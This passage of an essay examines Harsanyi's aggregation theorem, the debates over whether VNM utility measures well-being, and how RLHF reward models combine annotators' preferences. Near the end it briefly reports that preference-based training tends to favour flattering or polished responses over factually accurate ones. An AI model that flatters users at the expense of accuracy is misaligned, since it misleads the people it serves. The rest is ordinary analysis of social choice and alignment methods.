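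Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for risk neutrality about well-being. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that everyone has essentially the same utility function of well-being, and hence that the same attitude to risk in well-being is correct for everyone. If there must be a single attitude, neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor daring. This argument gives neutrality rather slight support. A critic who finds it incredible that one attitude is correct for everyone, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, may take that implication as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

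In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) proposes to justify the hypothesis by combining different contexts in which we evaluate things. Harsanyi's theorem connects how we weigh possible outcomes with how we weigh different people's interests, and Broome extends the reasoning to different times in a life. If we can use the same numbers to weigh gains in all these contexts, we have more reason to think they measure how good the gains are. But the extension to times will not persuade people who think a life can be better or worse than the sum of its parts.

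Broome also uses the analogy of a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, it is as if a banana and a coconut in one pan balanced two apples in the other. That would suggest that the step from coconut to apple equals the step from apple to banana. In 2005, Weymark examined two proposals of this general kind. He did not find the first, Broome and Mathias Risse's appeal to mixing lotteries, normatively compelling. He found that the second, Broome's alone, needs a relation of strength of preference in addition to the expected utility axioms.

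This second finding also matters for Greaves, because strength of preference is just a ranking of exchanges. If people's strengths of preference are well defined independently of gambles, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantive claim and Sen was right to ask for an argument. If they aren't, there is no fact for the hypothesis to describe until someone stipulates one, as Greaves thinks Harsanyi did.

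### What no definition can change

Whichever quantity we call well-being, someone who accepts the premises and impartiality cannot be cautious about gambles with well-being but indifferent to how it is distributed. Broome calls this tie between attitudes to risk and to inequality a "remarkable link".

The link doesn't even require utilities. Take the outcome in which Ann has 10 units of w and Bob has none, and reason as follows:

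1. By impartiality, (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10), so a coin toss between them is as good as either.
2. In that toss, each person has an even chance of 10 or 0. The same is true of a toss that gives them both 10 or both 0, so the two tosses are equally good.
3. In the second toss Ann and Bob always fare alike, so its overall value should depend only on how good an even chance of 10 or 0 is for one person.

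It follows that (10, 0) is as good as giving both people the sure amount that is as good for each of them as the gamble. If the gamble is as good for each person as a sure 5, then (10, 0) is as good as (5, 5), and if it is as good as a sure 2.5, then (10, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5).

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove a general theorem along these lines. They show that a single ranking of prospects, covering comparisons within and between lives, uniquely determines the ranking of social lotteries, even if both rankings violate completeness, continuity and independence. They conclude that the core of the version of Harsanyi's theorem that includes impartiality has nothing to do with expected utility. They call the resulting views utilitarian but offer no argument for the label. They invite readers who side with Sen and Weymark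 to say "Harsanyi-style utilitarianism" instead.

### A utilitarian who has never thought about risk

Fleurbaey and Mongin start from their classical observer, who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up everyone's w. Each person's w need only rank outcomes in the same order as that person's u. The crucial assumption is that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it obeys the expected utility axioms and treats two lotteries as equally good whenever they are equally good for everyone. Given some technical conditions, such as continuity and enough variety in the possible combinations of well-being, they prove that u and w are cardinally equivalent after all.

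The proof compares two formulas for the same ranking. The observer ranks sure outcomes by the total of w. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking also goes by a weighted sum of the u's, so that sum must be some function of the total of w:

f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ.

If one unit of w moves from Bob to Ann, the left side doesn't change, so Ann's term on the right must rise by exactly as much as Bob's falls. Because this holds whatever levels they start from, a unit of w must always add the same amount to each person's term, so each u is a straight-line function of w. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that any other observer who meets his conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of w.

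If u = √w, the extension is impossible. The classical observer ranks (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) as equally good. Let a and b be the weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities. For (5, 5) to be as good as (10, 0), we need a√5 + b√5 = a√10, so b/a must be √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For (5, 5) to be as good as (0, 10), a/b must also be about 0.41, but it is about 2.41 if b/a is 0.41.

Fleurbaey and Mongin deny that they beg the question, because none of their assumptions entails the conclusion by itself. They see only two ways to escape the conclusion: to say that Harsanyi's conditions are irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, or to reject the conditions themselves. But a prioritarian has a third way, which is to accept all the conditions and conclude, in the square-root case, that the classical observer ranks sure outcomes wrongly. A utilitarian can't accept all the conditions in that case. Someone who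 maximises expected total w, for example, will prefer a coin toss that gives Ann and Bob either 10 each or 0 each to a sure 3 each, although the toss is worse for both of them. So the theorem shows that classical utilitarianism is compatible with Harsanyi's conditions only if well-being matches VNM utility, but it doesn't show that the two match.

Greaves's objection that such formal additions are uninterpreted mathematics applies to w here. Her article went online in August 2016 and cites Fleurbaey and Mongin's work as an unpublished manuscript. She describes the general approach as imposing axioms that "more or less directly" require the two scales to agree. That description fits an earlier proposal of Mongin's, which links gambles to exchanges by an explicit axiom and which Fleurbaey and Mongin themselves call question-begging. The description is less fair to a theorem from which the agreement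 follows indirectly.

They can also answer the charge that w has no interpretation by treating it as a variable that stands for any scale to which "well-being" might have referred. Their theorem then holds for each candidate scale, but a classical utilitarian can accept Harsanyi's conditions only on the scales cardinally equivalent to VNM utility. This might even help Greaves, because if those conditions are reasonable, charity towards Bentham and his successors counts in favour of the scale on which their doctrine is consistent with the conditions.

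### Is there a sum at all?

Few authors have replied to Greaves directly, and no published article seems to be devoted to answering her. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk come closest. They grant that expected utility theory can look like a uniquely natural way to make well-being quantitative, but respond with their list of alternative ways to do so. Work by the philosopher Jacob Nebel raises a different difficulty, which would remain even if everyone adopted Harsanyi's definition.

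Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, points out that a cardinal scale isn't enough to make sums of what it measures meaningful. If two objects each have a temperature of 2 °C, their temperatures don't meaningfully add up to 4 °C. One can add differences, such as the number of degrees by which each object is above freezing. Length and mass are additive because addition represents a natural way of combining objects, such as laying rods end to end, and because their scales have a non-arbitrary zero.

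Harsanyi's stipulation supplies neither of these. This hardly matters while the population stays the same, since one can rank outcomes by adding up people's gains and losses, but it matters once the number of people can vary. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have 5 units and that a third person could come to exist with 2. Adding that person would raise the total from 10 to 12. If we first subtract 3 from every number, as a cardinal scale permits, adding that person would lower the total from 4 to 3.

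Nebel looks for a way of combining lives that works like laying rods end to end. Joining segments into one long life would work, but only if the order of good and bad periods doesn't affect how good a life is, and if enough barely worthwhile segments could outweigh any wonderful life. Putting lives side by side in a population works if the goodness of a population is the total goodness of its lives, which many people who talk about total well-being deny. Nebel also considers one person living many lives in succession, which may not be possible and which would make it better to repeat a good life any number of times. He claims only that we can't take the sum of well-being for granted, not that these commitments are unacceptable.

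Nebel has also argued, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, that Harsanyi's theorem neither presupposes nor implies interpersonal comparisons of well-being. Broome had held that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey had held that one can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, because the theorem adds up contributions to the value of the whole outcome, and the weights convert each person's utilities into those contributions. On this reading, even someone who adopts Harsanyi's definition needs a separate account of what makes a unit of Ann's well-being equal to a unit of Bob's. Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that such an account exists.

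## What does the dispute mean for AI systems trained on many people's preferences?

Developers of AI systems also have to combine what different people want, and some researchers who study how to do this cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add up people's utilities. But the utilities they add aren't derived from people's preferences between gambles, so they may not be the ones the theorem is about.

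### How comparisons become scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to steer a language model after its initial training on text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how RLHF handles conflicting preferences. Annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, r. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with a high expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

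The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the chance that someone picks response x over response y at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses either one is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. One can also use the formula in reverse to infer the gap between two scores from how consistently people choose between the responses. This makes the scale cardinal, like that of VNM utility. But its unit is consistency of choice, so it is more like a count of barely noticeable differences than a measure based on gambles.

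How consistently people prefer one response to another can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements to a response: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

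When many people supply the comparisons, the frequencies also depend on how many people prefer each response. According to a theorem set out by Halpern and colleagues, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

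Such a ranking can depend on which alternatives are in the data. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and these are the only two responses, A ranks first. If the data also include a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against its paraphrase, an average of 70 per cent. B therefore overtakes A, even though nobody's VNM utilities for A and B need have changed.

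### How alignment researchers use Harsanyi

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want a reward model to rank responses by the average of all users' utilities. In an appendix, they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify this target and conclude that adding utilities "is justified under widely accepted axioms". They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern sure outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. They cite Harsanyi's 1955 article but nothing by Sen, Weymark or Greaves.

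They show that standard RLHF can favour a response with much lower average utility. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer one response by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 per cent prefer its rival by 10 units. The rival is better by 2.3 units on average. But the majority pick their favourite 73 per cent of the time, which alone makes up 51 per cent of all choices, so standard training gives that response the higher score however strongly the minority prefer the rival.

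Standard training tries to match the frequencies of people's choices. The sign estimator instead finds scores that put the chosen response ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the lead. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct order of average utilities if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The result depends on that symmetry. In the 70–30 example, the spread is lopsided, and the sign estimator would also favor the majority's choice.

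They tested the method on 200 simulated people. To create each one, they gave a language model a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and asked it how likely that person was to prefer one response to another. They derived each simulated person's utilities from these probabilities. Over 43,834 pairs of responses, standard training ranked the two responses differently from the average utility about 12 per cent of the time, and the sign estimator did so about 8 per cent of the time. The improvement is substantial, though the symmetry assumption did not hold in the data. But the benchmark is an average of Bradley–Terry utilities, so the test can't show whether those are the right utilities to average.

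Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also judge training methods by average utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more likely users are to choose the response with higher utility.

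They prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model, achieves roughly this figure. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, even with no limit on how far the model may move from the original. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs for comparison.

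These ratios also need a zero point, which VNM utility doesn't supply. If the best model has an average utility of 0.4 and the trained model 0.2, the ratio is 2. Adding 0.2 to every utility changes the ratio to 1.5, though everyone's preferences, including those about gambles, stay the same. Gölz and colleagues set the zero point by assuming a scale from 0 to 1.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely more on the theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, citing it to justify considering only weighted sums of individual utilities. They too assume that these utilities predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use expected utility to evaluate a model that chooses randomly between options. This is the right way to evaluate a lottery if the utilities are VNM utilities, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee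 that they are.

### One group of users, two totals

The difference between sure outcomes and lotteries matters for AI systems partly because a language model typically draws its response at random from many possible ones, which makes the model a lottery over responses. When developers maximise its expected score, they treat the scores as VNM utilities.

The two scales would match if people were Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to a multiple of its expected utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this as a common assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. For two sure outcomes, it gives the Bradley–Terry formula. If it also held for gambles, the same numbers would describe both how consistently people choose and which gambles they favour. This is an empirical hypothesis, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues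 point to evidence against it, such as people's aversion to losses and their tendency to misjudge high and low probabilities.

In an invented example, user 1 picks response A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry gaps are therefore 1 and 2, which puts B two-thirds of the way up from C to A. But user 1 is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, so B's VNM utility is halfway between theirs. User 2 ranks the responses in the opposite order, with VNM utilities of 0 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for C. For simplicity, user 2's choice frequencies give the same numbers, and both users' scales run from 0 to 1.

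| Option | User 1, from choice frequencies | User 1, from gambles | User 2, from either | Total using choice frequencies | Total using gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

B is the best response if we add the numbers from choice frequencies, but the worst if we add VNM utilities. The total based on choice frequencies also ranks B above the coin toss, although user 1 is indifferent between them and user 2 prefers the toss. This ranking violates ex ante Pareto, a premise of the theorem that was supposed to justify adding.

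The trouble can arise with a single user, so it doesn't depend on how much weight each user gets. User 1 prefers a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C to B, because the gamble's value is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. A system that goes by choice frequencies would assign B a value of 0.67, and so would choose B for user 1 over the gamble.

Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to add VNM utilities, whether or not they call them "well-being". Sen's objection is about whether the resulting sum is a sum of welfare, so it doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a system that satisfies the premises. Anyone who adds other scores can't cite the theorem in support, and Greaves's argument doesn't help them, because it defends Harsanyi's right to call VNM utility "well-being".

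There may still be reasons to add other scores. One could hold, in the spirit of Sen, that welfare has its own scale, that choice frequencies measure it, and that overall good is the sum of everyone's welfare. In the example, this view implies that B is best and that ex ante Pareto is false. The view is consistent, but it needs an argument for summing welfare that doesn't rely on Harsanyi.

### Asking how much better

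Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the most preferred model from data that record only which response is better, because such data don't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. They propose asking people how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with another.

They collected such judgements from five annotators on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair with a high stated payment, the prompt was about common data structures, and the worse response was an error message. In a pair with a low payment, both responses were accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

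Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then tested how well each predicted payments outside its training data. The model trained on payments had a 56 per cent smaller mean squared error. The size of the difference suggests that the payments aren't just noise and that the Bradley–Terry scale doesn't already contain the same information, although some improvement is expected when a model is trained on the same kind of data it has to predict.

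Stated payments measure how much people value an improvement, so someone who would pay five dollars for one improvement and one dollar for another treats the first as five times as large. Whether these amounts match VNM utilities is a version of the question that divides Harsanyi from Sen. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility rises in proportion to money. That assumption fails if people are cautious about gambles with money, and the payments may then differ from VNM utilities, as choice frequencies can. The direct way to measure VNM utility would be to ask annotators about gambles between responses, as in the example of the banana, the coconut and the strawberry.

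Their project also differs from Harsanyi's in whose preferences count. They interpret the ranking of models as the developer's own and say they are not combining the preferences of a group. To make payments comparable, they divide each annotator's figures by that annotator's standard deviation. They call this harmless because multiplying all of one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change that person's ranking. In a sum over several people, however, this rescaling would change how much each person counts.

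### Weights between people

Measuring each person's utilities more accurately would still not determine these weights. Even if a dataset of comparisons records who made each one, it shows no more than Harsanyi's separate rankings do about how one person's gains compare with another's.

Bradley–Terry models express everyone's utilities in the same unit, but this does not clearly fill the gap. Aouad and colleagues, for example, assume that the random element in people's choices has the same spread for everyone. Yet two users might rank all gambles alike while one of them chooses more consistently. If one picks the option they prefer 73 per cent of the time and the other 88 per cent, the model places the second user's utilities twice as far apart. That user would then count for twice as much in the sum, and it is hard to see why choosing more consistently should give someone more weight.

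Standard RLHF has roughly the opposite bias. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, pooled training gives less weight to users whose choices are more predictable. Their influence approaches zero as their choices approach certainty. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid building in either bias by leaving the weights for the system's designers to choose. This makes the ethical decision explicit, but Harsanyi's theorem gives no guidance on how to make it.

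### Preferences and well-being

Feedback data record what people prefer, whereas Greaves argues that a defence of utilitarianism ultimately needs "a representation of betterness". Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe three ways actual preferences can fail to match well-being. People have preferences about matters other than their own lives, such as those that lead them to give to charity. They may have circular preferences, preferring ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. They may also be misinformed, like a man who prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. The standard remedy is to count only the self-regarding preferences a person would have if rational and fully informed.

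Annotators' choices are often far from this ideal. In Whitfill and Slocum's study, the people who stated payments were judging responses from existing collections of conversations, not answers to their own questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their method to preferences about who should receive a kidney and whom to save from a runaway trolley. A participant's view about which patient should get a kidney is mainly about the patients. The sum of participants' utilities for such decisions reflects how strongly they hold their views, and may reveal little about how well anyone's life goes.

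Misinformation is a problem even when people judge answers to their own questions. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies finding that preference-based measures often favor longer, more polished or more flattering responses, sometimes at the expense of factual accuracy. If every user prefers a flattering answer that will mislead them, ex ante Pareto requires us to rank that answer above the honest one when the principle is applied to preferences, but may require the reverse when it is applied to what is better for each person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that combined preferences may not reflect welfare, and propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role that the people affected could agree on.

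### When people disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's framework, everyone accepts the same probabilities. People who compare AI responses about vaccines or taxes often disagree about the probabilities, and their choices reflect what they believe as well as what they want.

Mongin and Pivato think this challenges any use of the theorem, not only its use in defending utilitarianism. They use Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. If two people agree about at least one pair of options but have different utilities, and both they and the overall ranking obey Savage's axioms, then the overall ranking can respect unanimity only if the two people have the same probabilities. Harsanyi's premises therefore contradict one another when the two people differ in both utilities and probabilities.

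Suppose Ann and Bob ask an AI system whether to support a reform. If the reform succeeds, Ann gets a utility of 1 and Bob gets 0. If it fails, Bob gets 1 and Ann gets 0. Without the reform, each gets 0.6. Ann thinks success is 80 per cent likely, and Bob thinks failure is 80 per cent likely, so each expects 0.8 from the reform and prefers it. But total utility is 1 with the reform, whether it succeeds or fails, and 1.2 without it. A system that maximises expected total utility will therefore recommend the status quo, even though both prefer the reform, whatever single set of probabilities it uses.

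The machine-learning paper *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) mentions this problem as a caveat to Harsanyi's theorem. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows what a machine must do if it is never to pass up an option that everyone prefers given their own beliefs. The machine must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's beliefs, and over time it must give more weight to people whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

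In the example, such a machine would recommend the reform. If the reform then failed, Bob's weight relative to Ann's would rise fourfold, because he gave failure a probability of 80 per cent and she gave it 20 per cent. Both could accept this arrangement in advance, since each expects to gain influence. But the machine would no longer be maximising a sum with fixed weights, the kind that Harsanyi's theorem supports.
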